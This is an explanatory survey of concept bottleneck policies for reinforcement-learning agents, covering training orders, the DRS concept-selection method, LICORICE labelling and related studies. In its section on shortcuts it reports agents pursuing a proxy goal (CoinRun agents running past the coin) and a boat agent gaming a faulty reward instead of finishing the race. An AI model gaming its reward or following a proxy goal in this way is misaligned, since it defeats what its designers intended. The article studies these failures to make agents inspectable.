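# Concept bottleneck policies for reinforcement-learning agents

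## What a concept bottleneck policy is

A concept bottleneck policy is a reinforcement-learning agent that first turns its observations into values for human-named concepts, such as the height of a ball, and then chooses an action from those values alone. Researchers build such agents because the usual kind, a neural network that maps pixels directly to actions, gives people very little to check. With a bottleneck, a person can read the concept values at any moment of play, compare them with the screen, and overwrite one to see what the agent does.

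### One frame of Pong

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward, without examples of the right answer. In the Atari game Pong, for example, two paddles knock a ball back and forth. At each time step the agent receives a *state* s, roughly the picture on the screen. A single picture does not show which way the ball is moving, so Atari agents usually get the last few. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) gave the ordinary deep agents they trained for comparison a stack of four black-and-white frames. The agent then picks an *action* a. In Pong only "up" and "down" matter, since the other buttons have the same effect as doing nothing. The game returns a *reward* r, which is +1 when the opponent misses, −1 when the agent misses and 0 on nearly every other step.

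A *policy*, written π, is the rule that takes states to actions, or more often to probabilities of actions. Training aims at a policy with a high *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point that the agent wins 40 steps from now adds 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, to the return at this frame. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. If the ball is coming in above the paddle, Q(s, up) might be 0.6 and Q(s, down) −0.5 (invented numbers). The best policy takes the action with the larger Q.

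Most experiments on concept bottleneck policies use a *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts the weights of the policy network directly. After the agent plays for a while, the algorithm estimates the *advantage* of each action the agent took, which is Q(s, a) − V(s), using a second network (the "critic") to estimate V. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. The usual choice, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how far one update can move the policy and adds a small bonus for keeping the choice of action somewhat random. This procedure does not constrain *why* the policy prefers "up" at a given frame, so the policy can rely on any internal feature that correlates with reward.

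### From labels to actions

The bottleneck itself comes from supervised learning, where every training example carries the right answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, worked with knee x-rays and photographs of birds. For an x-ray x, one part of their network predicts ten concepts c that radiologists already use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A second part predicts the severity of the arthritis, y, from those ten numbers:

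g: x → c, f: c → y, prediction = f(g(x))

The image can affect the prediction only through the concept values. Building such a model requires only resizing one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit per concept, and adding a loss term that pulls each unit towards the label people gave that concept. The labels are needed only during training. The idea predates 2020. Koh and colleagues point to versions from 2009 that recognised faces and animals, but end-to-end networks soon surpassed them in accuracy.

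To get a policy, put an action where the label y was:

π(s) = f(g(s))

Here g is the *concept predictor* and f the *action selector*. The formula barely changes, but f now has to learn from reward, because nobody supplies the correct action for a Pong frame. The training data also change as the policy improves, because a better player reaches situations that a beginner never sees. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) point out in *LICORICE* that a concept predictor trained only on a random policy's games may miss concepts that start to matter later.

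Concepts come in several forms, and one frame of Pong can show three of them. Suppose the ball is 80 pixels from the top of the screen and the agent's paddle, on the right, is 104 pixels from the top. One frame earlier, the ball was slightly further left.

- A property of an object: the ball's height is 80.
- A relation between objects: the ball is 24 pixels above the paddle.
- A statement in words: "the ball is moving towards me", which is true here.

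An action selector could play decently using only the last two concepts, by moving the paddle up whenever the ball is approaching and is more than a few pixels above it. A person can read that rule and object to it, which is hard to do with a few million weights. Concepts can also be converted from one form to another, though this can require many more of them. Ye and colleagues describe Pong with seven concepts that take many discrete values, and count 1,848 when these are converted into yes/no statements.

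### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training orders, and the same choice comes up in reinforcement learning.

*Independent training* fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f on the true concept values. When the model runs, f receives g's predictions instead, including kinds of errors that were absent from f's training data.

*Sequential training* first fits g to the concept labels, then trains f on g's outputs without changing g. This lets f adapt to g's errors.

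*Joint training* fits both at once by minimising task loss + λ × concept loss. Gradients from the task loss therefore also reach g, and a larger λ puts more weight on matching the concepts to their labels.

As λ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary training without concepts, and as λ approaches infinity, it approaches the sequential order. In a policy, the reinforcement-learning loss replaces the task loss. The sequential order then corresponds to a *frozen predictor*, in which g stays fixed while PPO trains f on reward.

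The supervised results suggest why the order matters. The table gives the errors that Koh and colleagues measured on held-out data. The x-ray columns show root-mean-square error, and the bird columns show the share of wrong answers. They estimated concept error for the model without concepts by fitting a linear predictor to its internal activity.

| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
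|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and the training order made little difference. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy, and joint training recovered most of the loss. Koh and colleagues attribute this gain to the freedom to modify the concepts to suit the task. Joint training changed the concept values in a way that raised species accuracy by about four percentage points, but the average concept error (last column), the usual check on concept quality, did not rise. The change may have refined the concepts, or it may have added extra information about the species to their values. Average error cannot be used to distinguish these possibilities.

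Three more terms describe what can pass through the bottleneck or around it.

A *residual* is an extra unlabelled vector that f receives along with the concepts. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues added one in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) so that a policy could use information missing from the expert's list of concepts. They expected interpretability to fall as the residual grew.

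An *intervention* overwrites a predicted concept value, usually with the true one, while the policy runs. If g predicts that the ball is below the paddle when it is above, a person can correct the prediction, and f will choose an action using the corrected value. However, a residual may still carry the original mistake.

*Leakage* is task-relevant information in the predicted concept values that the true values do not contain. For example, a predictor might output 0.93 for "the ball is moving towards me" when the opponent's paddle is high and 0.97 when the paddle is low. A reader would take both values to mean "yes", but f can learn to use the difference.

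### Learning the wrong thing from the right reward

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts reward in training but that the designer did not intend the agent to use. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, must get past obstacles that kill on contact, and earns the game's only reward by reaching a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them.

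Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents to get a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had earned exactly the same reward, so reward alone could not have distinguished them, and going right appears to be easier to learn.

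The raw success rate can hide this. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and found that it still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way, and the trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava better. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept moving right past it.

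Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic. They averaged its value estimates over 950 images and found them much higher near the end of a level, while a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent walked through it all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimates were highest just in front of it. So the policy had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "be at the wall". I find this the most awkward result for anyone who hopes to identify a single goal in an agent, because the policy and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin.

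Agents ignored the coin far less often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. To use this fix, someone must first guess that the coin's position is the problem.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) named this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization* in a paper of the same title. They define it as a case where an agent in a new setting can still do the intended task, but its behaviour fits some other goal that also did well in training. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the network need not contain any representation of a goal. A concept bottleneck provides a different kind of evidence by showing which named quantities the choice of action depends on.

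A badly written reward is a separate problem, although the result can look similar from outside. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, which the AI Incident Database also records. Players of the boat-racing game CoastRunners see the aim as finishing the race, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route, so the agent could score highly without finishing. The Atari game Kangaroo has the same flaw. The mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys earns more in total, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch them.

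Langosco and colleagues distinguish these problems by checking how the misbehaving agent scores on the reward that trained it. The boat scores well because it is doing what it is rewarded for, while the CoinRun agent scores badly once the coin moves. Removing a misleading feature could therefore help the CoinRun agent, but no choice of concepts would have sent the boat to the finish line while hitting the targets earned more reward.

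### The work so far

The literature on concept bottleneck policies is small. *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a 2022 workshop paper by Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues, introduced the name and used interventions to find out whether agents in a team were coordinating. Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), sets out the method in full. Also in 2023, Zabounidis and colleagues tested such policies on teams that play tag, in simulation and on real robots. In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues added relations between objects to the bottleneck with SCoBots, which they tested on nine Atari games. Ye and colleagues then worked on reducing the number of labels required, and their LICORICE algorithm needed at most 500 in three environments and at most 5,000 in two harder ones. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*,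 by Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), proposed a way to choose the concepts automatically from a list of candidates. Three of these projects come from Carnegie Mellon University, and nearly all the tests use games.

This work addresses two questions. The first is whether the bottleneck reveals that an agent has learned the wrong goal. For example, a CoinRun policy might have the concepts "distance to the coin" and "distance to the right-hand end". On the training levels the two distances are practically the same and both concepts can be perfectly accurate, so the evidence has to come from which one the action selector uses. The second question is whether training for reward corrupts the concepts that a person reads. If it does, a policy whose only concept is "distance to the coin" could still run to the wall at the right-hand end, because the value labelled "distance to the coin" could also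 encode the wall's position.

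## Choosing which concepts the agent may use

A concept bottleneck policy has to treat two states the same way if they have the same concept values. The choice of concepts therefore limits the agent's return. If the concepts for Pong include the heights of the ball and the paddle but not the ball's direction, the agent cannot distinguish an approaching ball from one moving toward the opponent, however long PPO trains the action selector.

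Designers usually choose concepts by trial and error. They write a list, train a policy, look at its score and revise the list. Raman and colleagues turned the choice into an optimisation problem, which they call *decision-relevant selection* (DRS). DRS picks k concepts from a list of candidates, which someone still has to supply.

### When a set of concepts is sufficient

An agent can play perfectly if all the states that share a set of concept values also share an optimal action. Raman and colleagues aim for something stricter, namely that states with the same concept values should have the same Q-values for every action. To measure how far a set falls short of this, they start with the *Q-distance* between two states, which is the largest gap between their Q-values for any one action:

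D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The *abstraction error* ε is the largest Q-distance between any two states that the concepts do not separate. If ε = 0, the concepts lose nothing that matters for the return.

The measure comes with a guarantee, which Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved for any scheme that groups states with similar Q-values. Let V* be the value of the best unrestricted policy and V the value of the policy that looks best when the agent sees only the groups. Then, in every state,

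V* − V ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared because errors build up in two ways. Treating a group of states as one can shift the Q-values by up to ε/(1 − γ). The agent may then choose a worse action, and it may repeat that mistake at every later step, which multiplies the error by another 1/(1 − γ).

### A ring of four states

Raman and colleagues illustrate the idea with four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can move left, move right or stay. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins in state 1 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The agent may use only one concept, either "the number is even" or "the number is divisible by 3".

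They do not state γ for this example, but γ = 0.9 reproduces their figures. An agent that stays in state 1 or 3 forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From state 2 or 4, it gets no reward on the first step and moves to an adjacent state, so the value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The optimal Q-values follow from these values. For example, moving left from state 1 has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1.

| State | Left | Stay | Right |
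|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |

The concept "even" groups state 1 with state 3, and state 2 with state 4. The two states in each group have identical rows, so ε = 0. The agent can stay on odd numbers and move on even ones, which is optimal and gives an average value of 9.5 over the four starting states.

The concept "divisible by 3" separates only state 3 from the rest, so the agent must take the same action in states 1, 2 and 4. The value of "stay" differs between states 1 and 2 by 10 − 8.1 = 1.9, which makes ε = 1.9. The agent's best policy is to stay in state 3 and move right everywhere else (or left, by symmetry). State 3 is still worth 10 and state 2 is still worth 9, but the agent now leaves state 1 when it should stay, so state 1 falls to 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 and state 4 to 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19. The average is 9.07,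 which Raman and colleagues give as 9.1.

For this concept the bound on the loss is 2 × 1.9 / 0.1² = 380, but no state in the ring can be worth more than 10, and the true loss is 0.9 in state 1, 0.81 in state 4 and zero elsewhere. Abel and colleagues call the bound meaningless once it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the highest value possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. This happens at ε = 0.05 when γ = 0.9, and at ε = 0.005 when γ = 0.99. The bound is therefore useful for ranking sets of concepts, but it guarantees that a policy built on them will perform well only if ε is almost zero.

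The bound can also be large for a concept set that loses no reward. In a long corridor with a coin worth a reward of 1 at the right-hand end, the best action is always "right", so an agent with no concepts could play perfectly. But with γ = 0.9, going right is worth 1 next to the coin and only about 0.39 from ten steps away. The abstraction error is therefore at least 0.61, which makes the bound at least 122.

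### From the measure to an algorithm

Training a policy on every possible subset of concepts would take far too long. DRS instead starts from a single ordinary policy without concepts, records the states it visits and estimates Q-values for them with a separate network. It then solves an *integer programme*, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers, here yes/no choices. For each candidate concept, the programme decides whether to select it. For each pair of states, it tracks whether the selected concepts separate them. The aim is to minimise the total Q-distance over the pairs that remain together, under these rules:

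- DRS may select at most k concepts.
- A pair counts as separated only if some selected concept has different values in the two states.
- A pair may count as separated only if all pairs with a larger Q-distance do too.
- Among the pairs where the original policy takes different actions, the concepts must separate at least a share ρ.

In the ring with k = 1, "even" leaves a total distance of 0 and "divisible by 3" leaves 1.9 + 1.9 + 0 = 3.8, so DRS picks "even".

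Raman and colleagues prove that with ρ = 0 the solution has the smallest abstraction error of any set of k concepts. The proof depends on separating pairs in order of their Q-distance. But in the experiments they dropped this ordering rule because it hurt performance, and they set ρ to 0.75. The theorem therefore does not cover the version they tested, which minimises a sum that can be small even if it includes one very bad pair.

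Raman and colleagues also prove that the selection problem is NP-hard, so a method that solves every large case quickly is unlikely. The problem is manageable in the games because an agent encounters few combinations of concept values. In 200,000 steps of Pong, with 228 candidate concepts, they counted only 1,951 distinct combinations. Selection took under ten minutes in every environment, while training a policy took hours.

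DRS assumes that the concept predictor is always right. A variant for imperfect predictors, DRS-log, accounts for each concept's accuracy p and assumes that errors are random and independent. If a concept differs between two states, its predicted values will also differ when both predictions are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². With p = 0.85, that is about 0.75, and two such concepts together separate the pair about 93% of the time. DRS-log therefore benefits from selecting concepts that separate the same pair of states, whereas DRS gains nothing from separating a pair twice.

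The independence assumption is important because Raman and colleagues show that every selection fails if an adversary can choose where the errors fall. The adversary takes the two states with the largest Q-distance and, in one of them, flips the predicted value of every concept that separates them. In the ring, it only has to make the predictor mistake state 1 for an even number. States 1, 2 and 4 then look the same, and the perfect concept becomes exactly as bad as "divisible by 3". Because one wrong state is enough, a predictor in a game with millions of states could be more than 99.99% accurate and still have the largest possible abstraction error. Even without an adversary, a real predictor's errors are unlikely to be independent, since a blurred or crowded frame can cause errors in several concepts at once.

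### How well the selected concepts work

Raman and colleagues tested DRS in five environments. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in MiniGrid it has to fetch a key and unlock a door. Pong and Boxing are Atari games. In Glucose the agent chooses insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The candidate concepts were yes/no thresholds on measured quantities, such as "the paddle's height is above 0". DRS could keep a quarter of them, or 3 of 12 in CartPole, 11 of 44 in MiniGrid and 57 of 228 in Pong.

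The experiments compare DRS with three simpler methods. One selects concepts at random. The "variance" baseline gives priority to concepts that are true about as often as they are false. The "greedy" baseline gives priority to concepts for which Q-values vary least among the states where the concept is true and among those where it is false. PPO then trained a policy on each selection, with six seeds. The table shows DRS's margin over the best alternative.

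| Environment | True concept values | Predicted values, after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | +159% | +40% |
| MiniGrid | +28% | +87% |
| Pong | no gain | +4% |
| Boxing | +5% | +0.5% |
| Glucose | +44% | not tested |

These are relative gains, so a weak baseline makes them look large. In MiniGrid, though, DRS did better because it selected three of the four concepts for the direction the agent is facing, while the variance and greedy baselines selected none. Without the direction, a policy cannot determine where a step forward will take the agent.

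In further CartPole runs, agents with two concepts scored at most 38 out of 100, while agents with three concepts at 95% accuracy reached 77. At 85% accuracy, the score never exceeded 43. In MiniGrid, more accurate concepts mainly sped up training, and additional concepts raised the final score.

Pong is the odd case, because DRS did poorly there with true concept values but matched or beat every baseline when a neural network predicted them. Raman and colleagues suggest that the action selector could make better use of uncertainty with the selected concepts. Another possible explanation, which they did not test, is leakage, since their predictors passed on unrounded outputs. The output for "the ball is above the middle" may rise steadily with the ball's height, so the action selector could read the height from what is supposed to be a yes/no concept. This would raise the ceiling that the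 selected concepts are meant to impose.

The last column of the table also needs care, because DRS had the highest reward both before and after interventions. In MiniGrid, Pong and Boxing, but not CartPole, Raman and colleagues stopped policy training early and gave the concept predictors only one pass over the data, to leave room for interventions to improve the reward. They then corrected a random half of the concepts in all four environments. In CartPole, correcting half the concepts raised the DRS policy's reward by 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. They likewise prove only that the better concept set stays ahead after interventions, and the proof assumes that a smaller abstraction error means a higher return.

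Raman and colleagues also report that DRS recovers concepts that people had picked by hand. They tested this on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used for their species results. The collection has 312 attributes, of which most researchers use 112. DRS selected the same 112, and with only 80 attributes it came within 0.6% of the accuracy achieved with that set. But the variance baseline also selected those 112. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, describe them as the attributes predominantly present in at least ten species. The "manual" set thus follows a frequency rule, which variance would be expected to match, so agreement with it is weak evidence that DRS can replace an expert. Raman and colleagues did not compare DRS's selections with hand-picked concepts for any of the games.

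### If the original policy relies on a shortcut

DRS determines relevance from the Q-values and visited states of an existing agent, so a flaw in that agent can carry over into the concepts. This follows from how the method works, though Raman and colleagues did not test it.

In CoinRun, the candidate concepts might be "the coin is near" and "the end wall is near". On the training levels, both are true at the same times, so they separate the same pairs of states. DRS therefore gains nothing by selecting both and has no basis for choosing between them. If it selects the wall concept, the new policy will be unable to follow the coin to a new location, because nothing in its bottleneck refers to the coin.

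Collecting states from levels with a moved coin would not fix this if the Q-values still came from the old agent. Langosco and colleagues examined a critic that responded to the end wall but not to the coin. With a critic like that, two states that differ only in the coin's position have a Q-distance close to zero, so DRS would treat the coin as irrelevant.

There is some evidence that DRS tolerates a poor source policy. In MiniGrid it still gave optimal results when the original policy had trained for only 100,000 steps. Raman and colleagues also prove that if no estimated Q-value is wrong by more than δ, the abstraction error of the chosen set is at most 4δ above the minimum. But unlike a policy that has not finished training, one that relies on a shortcut may have very accurate values in familiar states and badly wrong values in the states that would distinguish the two goals. In that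 case δ is large and the bound is loose.

An agent can create its own shortcut. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) built a maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. Once the agent has settled on one route for each colour, its location reveals which signal it saw, so it no longer needs to remember the signal. They trained agents with PPO, then tested them on a version with ice that pushed them from one route to the other, and the agents could no longer choose the correct goal. Averaged over ten seeds, the agents' return on the icy version rose at first during training, then fell as they committed to fixed routes.

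Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding*. They distinguish variables that are enough to predict rewards and transitions everywhere from those that are enough only along the paths a particular policy takes. They prove that a policy may need fewer variables on its own paths than the task requires, and that it may even need a variable that is irrelevant to the task. DRS works from the visited states, so it would overlook variables needed only outside them. In the maze, any two visited states with different signals would also differ in location after the first move, so "the signal was green" would seem unnecessary beyond the start.

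More varied experience helped. DQN, an algorithm that learns from a store of past play, coped with the ice when it kept the last 100,000 steps but got worse when it kept only 10,000. Replacing 20% of actions with random ones protected the PPO agents in this maze, though random noise was not enough in another environment, where the agent had to collect a key. A later paper, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), argues that training on the advantage also weakens policy confounding. But PPO already uses the advantage, and the PPO agents still failed on the ice. For DRS, the obvious precaution is to collect states from several policies and from random play, but this would not separate the coin from the wall if they always appeared together.

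Pong would be a natural place to look for the problem because its 228 candidate concepts include the height and speed of the opponent's paddle, which Delfosse and colleagues pruned. But Raman and colleagues list only the concepts DRS selected for MiniGrid, not those for Pong.

Another way to measure relevance is to disable a concept in a trained policy and see how far performance falls, as Zabounidis and colleagues did with robots playing tag. *Prism* (2026) includes such a test on a Go-playing agent that assigns each position to one of a set of numbered concepts. The agent won every game against GnuGo. Replacing its moves with random legal ones in the 15.4% of positions assigned to one concept cut its win rate to 51.8%. Disabling any one of three other concepts lowered the win rate by 7 to 9 percentage points, and disabling any one of 60 more lowered it by less than 5. This method directly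 measures what a policy depends on, but a shortcut would also score high if the policy depended on it heavily.

### Experts and language models

DRS can select only from a list of candidate concepts. Raman and colleagues wrote their candidates by hand, as thresholds on quantities they already knew described the game. For a less familiar task, a designer might ask a language model to suggest candidates.

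*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's choice of concepts with people's on simulated robot tasks. Given a description of a task, such as picking up something that can hold water, GPT-4 or a person chose which of 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures were relevant. The robot then learned from demonstrations in which it saw only the relevant objects. GPT-4's choices were about as effective as people's and took a fraction of the time. Robots trained with GPT-4's choices were also more robust to misleading correlations than robots trained by ordinary imitation.

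That robustness matters for the shortcut problem. A language model that works from a task description does not see the training levels, so it cannot be misled by the coin always lying next to a wall. Given the goal "get the coin", it would presumably list the coin as a concept. A description alone may not reveal which intermediate quantities the agent needs, such as the angular velocity of a pole. A sensible procedure might use a language model or an expert to keep the concepts that the goal mentions, and DRS to choose the rest. Nobody appears to have tried this for a concept bottleneck policy.

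Two related systems show that language models can write usable lists, but not that these lists are better than an expert's. In *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed the concepts for four real-world robot tasks, including brewing coffee. The policy completed more of the tasks than other concept-based methods did, but those methods used the same concepts, so the comparison does not test the list. In *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote code that computes new state features. This raised reward by 29% on average in simulated movement tasks, but the features were meant to speed up learning and may not mean much to a person.

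Studies of image classification also suggest that language models can propose poor concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists some that they proposed for recognising birds in photographs, including "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and several descriptions of song. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), general-purpose lists of concepts beat lists from language models by two to three percentage points on each of four networks.

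A concept list can be arbitrary even when the model that uses it is accurate. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), the researchers ran the same generation procedure twice and got 4,523 concepts the first time and 4,380 the second. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 71.95% and 71.89%, but the concepts and weights behind a given decision could be quite different. A designer who wants to know why an agent acts may therefore get different reasons for the same action from two lists that score equally well.

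Researchers can also use data to correct the language model's proposals. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) describes a statistical search that repeatedly prompts a language model for new concepts and checks them against the data. The search reached an accuracy of 0.665, compared with 0.583 for a list from a single request, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. *AnyBottle* (2026) adds concepts where a concept-based model's predictions still differ from those of a black-box "teacher". On three of its six image collections, 27 concepts or fewer were enough to reach 90% of the model's full accuracy. This method resembles DRS and carries the same risk that the model will reproduce the teacher's shortcuts.

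### How many concepts a person can read

Adding concepts can raise the best performance an agent can reach and never lowers it, but people have to label and read the extra concepts. Ye and colleagues set out to reduce the labeling. Ramaswamy and colleagues studied the reading by asking 125 online participants to mark which concepts were present in a photograph and then guess a classifier's answer. Each participant saw either explanations with a fixed number of concepts or example images.

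| Concepts shown | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Classifier's answer guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| None (example images) | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

When asked how many concepts they preferred, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32. The last column is more worrying than these preferences, because even with eight concepts, people predicted the classifier's output barely better than they did with a handful of examples.

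By that standard, the 57 concepts that DRS kept in Pong are too many. The comparison is a little unfair to DRS, since many of the concepts are thresholds on the same quantity, and a display could replace them with one number. But people may also be able to follow fewer concepts in a moving game than in a still photograph. A 2025 dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, names studies with people as the most pressing need for concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning.

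Large concept sets can also hurt the agent if its action selector is a readable rule. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), classifiers built from logical rules became less accurate as the number of concepts grew, while more flexible ones improved. The proposed explanation is that a rule of the form "A and B and C" fails if any of its concepts is wrong. If each concept is 95% accurate and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 66% with 8 concepts and 19% with 32. A person who reads the whole list has the same chance of seeing no errors.

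## Obtaining concept values from detectors, people and language models

An agent can use a concept only if something supplies its value in every frame. In most of the Atari experiments, OCAtari supplies these values by reading object positions from the game's memory. A robot with a camera has no game memory to read, so its concept values have to come from a network that learned them from labels provided by people or another model, or by finding objects in unlabelled images.

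Such a network makes mistakes. A wrong concept value may lead the agent to choose a worse action, and it may give the person reading it a false idea of what the agent is reacting to. The second problem can occur without the first, since some of the agents below earn nearly full reward with concept values that are mostly wrong.

### How LICORICE decides what to label

The simplest approach is to give every state the agent visits a concept label, as required by the joint training method that Zabounidis and colleagues used. When Ye and colleagues ran a single-agent version of that method, it used 1 million labels in the easiest environment and 15 million in Boxing, more than any team of people could supply.

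LICORICE starts from a fixed budget of labels and divides it equally over several rounds. Each round goes as follows:

1. The current policy plays. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the algorithm keeps each one only with a small probability, and it stops when it has several times more frames than it can afford to label.
2. Five separate concept predictors train from scratch on the labels collected so far.
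3. The annotator labels a batch of the frames on which the five predictors disagree most. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the round's budget runs out.
4. The policy's own concept predictor g continues its training on all the labels.
5. PPO trains the action selector f while g stays frozen, which also keeps reward from pushing hidden information into the concepts. The improved policy then collects the frames for the next round.

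In the pole-balancing task, for example, 500 labels over four rounds is 125 per round. The algorithm collects ten candidate frames for each label, or 1,250 per round. It keeps 2% of the frames from play, so each round takes about 62,500 steps.

LICORICE takes five rounds on Boxing and Pong. An action selector that learned from poor early concepts can get stuck, so LICORICE trains a new one from scratch in the last round. A penalty keeps the new selector close to the old policy, so that the agent still visits frames like those that have labels.

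For a concept with a fixed set of values, the disagreement α is the share of the N predictors that do not vote for the most popular value:

α(s) = 1 − (votes for the most popular value) / N

Suppose the five predictors place a key in columns 2, 2, 2, 3 and 5 of a grid. Then α = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, and the frame is a good candidate for labelling. If all five predict column 2, α = 0. For a numeric concept, LICORICE uses the variance of the predictions. Five estimates of a pole's angle at 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 have a variance of 0.00025.

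This measure cannot detect a mistake that all five predictors share. If the key lay beside the door in every labelled frame, all five might learn to report the door's position instead of the key's. They would then agree about a frame in which the key was somewhere else, so the measure would not lead LICORICE to request a label for it.

### What the labels bought

Ye and colleagues tested LICORICE in five environments in which the agent observes images. PixelCartPole is the pole-balancing task, with four numeric concepts for the position and speed of the cart and the pole. DoorKey is the key-and-door task on a small grid, with 12 concepts. In DynamicObstacles, the agent crosses a tiny grid while avoiding two moving balls, with 11 concepts. Boxing has eight concepts, the coordinates of both boxers in two successive frames. Pong has seven, which describe the ball and the agent's paddle but not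 the opponent's.

The paper describes the labels as perfect human annotation, but no person produced them. They came from the source code in the first three environments and from the game's memory in the two Atari games. Each "label" covers every concept in a frame, so 300 labels in DoorKey amount to 3,600 values and 5,000 in Pong to 35,000. A person can easily tell whether a door is open, but would find it much harder to estimate one of Pong's seven concepts, the jerk of a paddle (the rate at which its acceleration changes), from four frames. The experiments show how few labels are enough when the labels are correct, but they don't test how well people would label.

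The table compares LICORICE with three other ways to use the same labeling budget. "First frames" labels the frames that the agent sees first. "Early disagreement" applies the formula above but uses the whole budget at the start of training. "Random frames" labels frames at random moments. The last column shows joint training with unlimited labels. Each cell gives the reward as a share of PPO's reward with true concept values, followed by the concept error. The error is the share of wrong values, except in PixelCartPole, where it is the mean squared error. Figures are averages over five seeds.

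| Environment (labels) | First frames | Early disagreement | Random frames | LICORICE | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole (500) | 23%, 0.10 | 36%, 0.10 | 34%, 0.07 | 100%, 0.02 | 100%, 0.01 |
| DoorKey (300) | 46%, 0.46 | 76%, 0.39 | 89%, 0.27 | 99%, 0.05 | 100%, 0.00 |
| DynamicObstacles (300) | 79%, 0.01 | 99%, 0.00 | 98%, 0.02 | 99%, 0.00 | 97%, 0.00 |
| Boxing (3,000) | 87%, 0.32 | 83%, 0.20 | 96%, 0.14 | 100%, 0.05 | 100%, 0.00 |
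| Pong (5,000) | 98%, 0.54 | 94%, 0.57 | 94%, 0.60 | 100%, 0.24 | 100%, 0.00 |

LICORICE matched the reward of unlimited labelling in every environment tested, using a few hundred or a few thousand labels instead of millions. Its advantage over the other methods with a label budget was large in PixelCartPole and small or absent in DynamicObstacles and Pong.

The comparison somewhat favours LICORICE because Ye and colleagues raised the budget in each environment until LICORICE reached 99% of the maximum reward. With 300 labels in PixelCartPole, it reached only 28%, against 24% for random frames. They also chose the number of rounds using both reward and concept error, and measuring concept error requires true labels that the budget does not include.

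Different parts of the method mattered in different environments. Using the whole budget in one round cut the reward in PixelCartPole to 53%, because an agent that drops the pole early never sees the states that a good one needs to recognise. In DoorKey, labelling without thinning out the frames cut it to 78%. In DynamicObstacles, removing the disagreement step cut the average reward to 58%, with a standard deviation of 53 points across seeds, yet the concept error rounded to zero. Perhaps a few rare mistakes ruined some runs, or PPO may have failed in them for another reason.

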